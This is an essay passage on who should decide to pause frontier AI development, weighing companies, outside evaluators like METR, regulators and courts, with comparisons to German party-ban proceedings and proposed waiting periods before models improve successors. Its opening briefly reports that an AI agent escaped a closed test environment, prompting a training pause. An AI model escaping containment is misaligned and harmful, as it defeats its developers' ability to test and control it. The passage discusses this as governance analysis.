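AI companies now mostly decide for themselves when to act, and they can do so quickly. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. No court could have ordered either step as fast, and the developer has the best evidence.

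A company that pauses loses ground to its rivals, as OpenAI complained about its own pause, while the benefits of caution go mostly to other people. The company is therefore more likely to act too late than too early. German party bans differ because someone other than the party applies for them.

Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to ignore bad news, but they cannot order it to do anything, and they depend on it for access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review, though it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them. In a German ban case, the party sees the evidence against it and can dispute it in court.

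A regulator could demand the evidence in confidence and apply the same rule to every company in its jurisdiction, so that a cautious company would not fall behind its domestic rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants similar legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on AI that improves AI, and regulate the overall pace of progress. But he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

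The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei proposes a law requiring 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would give inspectors time for serious tests. The gap between the two waiting periods also shows how competition weakens a company's own rules, even when its chief executive thinks a stricter rule would be right for everybody.

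Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks all this is too little. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. If Lifland is right about the time needed, waiting for a model to cross a threshold is a mistake, because too little time would remain for that work.

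Regulators may act too late because they rely too much on what companies tell them, or too early because the public will blame them for a disaster but hardly notice if their restrictions prevent a new medicine from being invented. A government can also turn regulators against its critics more easily than it can turn judges against them.

Judges are the best protection against that kind of abuse. A hearing lets the developer challenge the tests, and a court has no stake in which company leads. But hearings take time. The Cologne court issued its order on urgent relief more than nine months after the AfD's classification, and time horizons would double two or three times in such a period.

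Parliament could set the thresholds and duties in advance and let a regulator impose a short pause as soon as a model crossed a threshold, before any court ruled. The pause would lapse unless a court confirmed it within a few weeks. The judges would have to decide whether the model had reached the level in the statute and whether the pause was proportionate, which are narrower questions than in a ban case. They could examine in closed session the evidence that METR was not allowed to publish.
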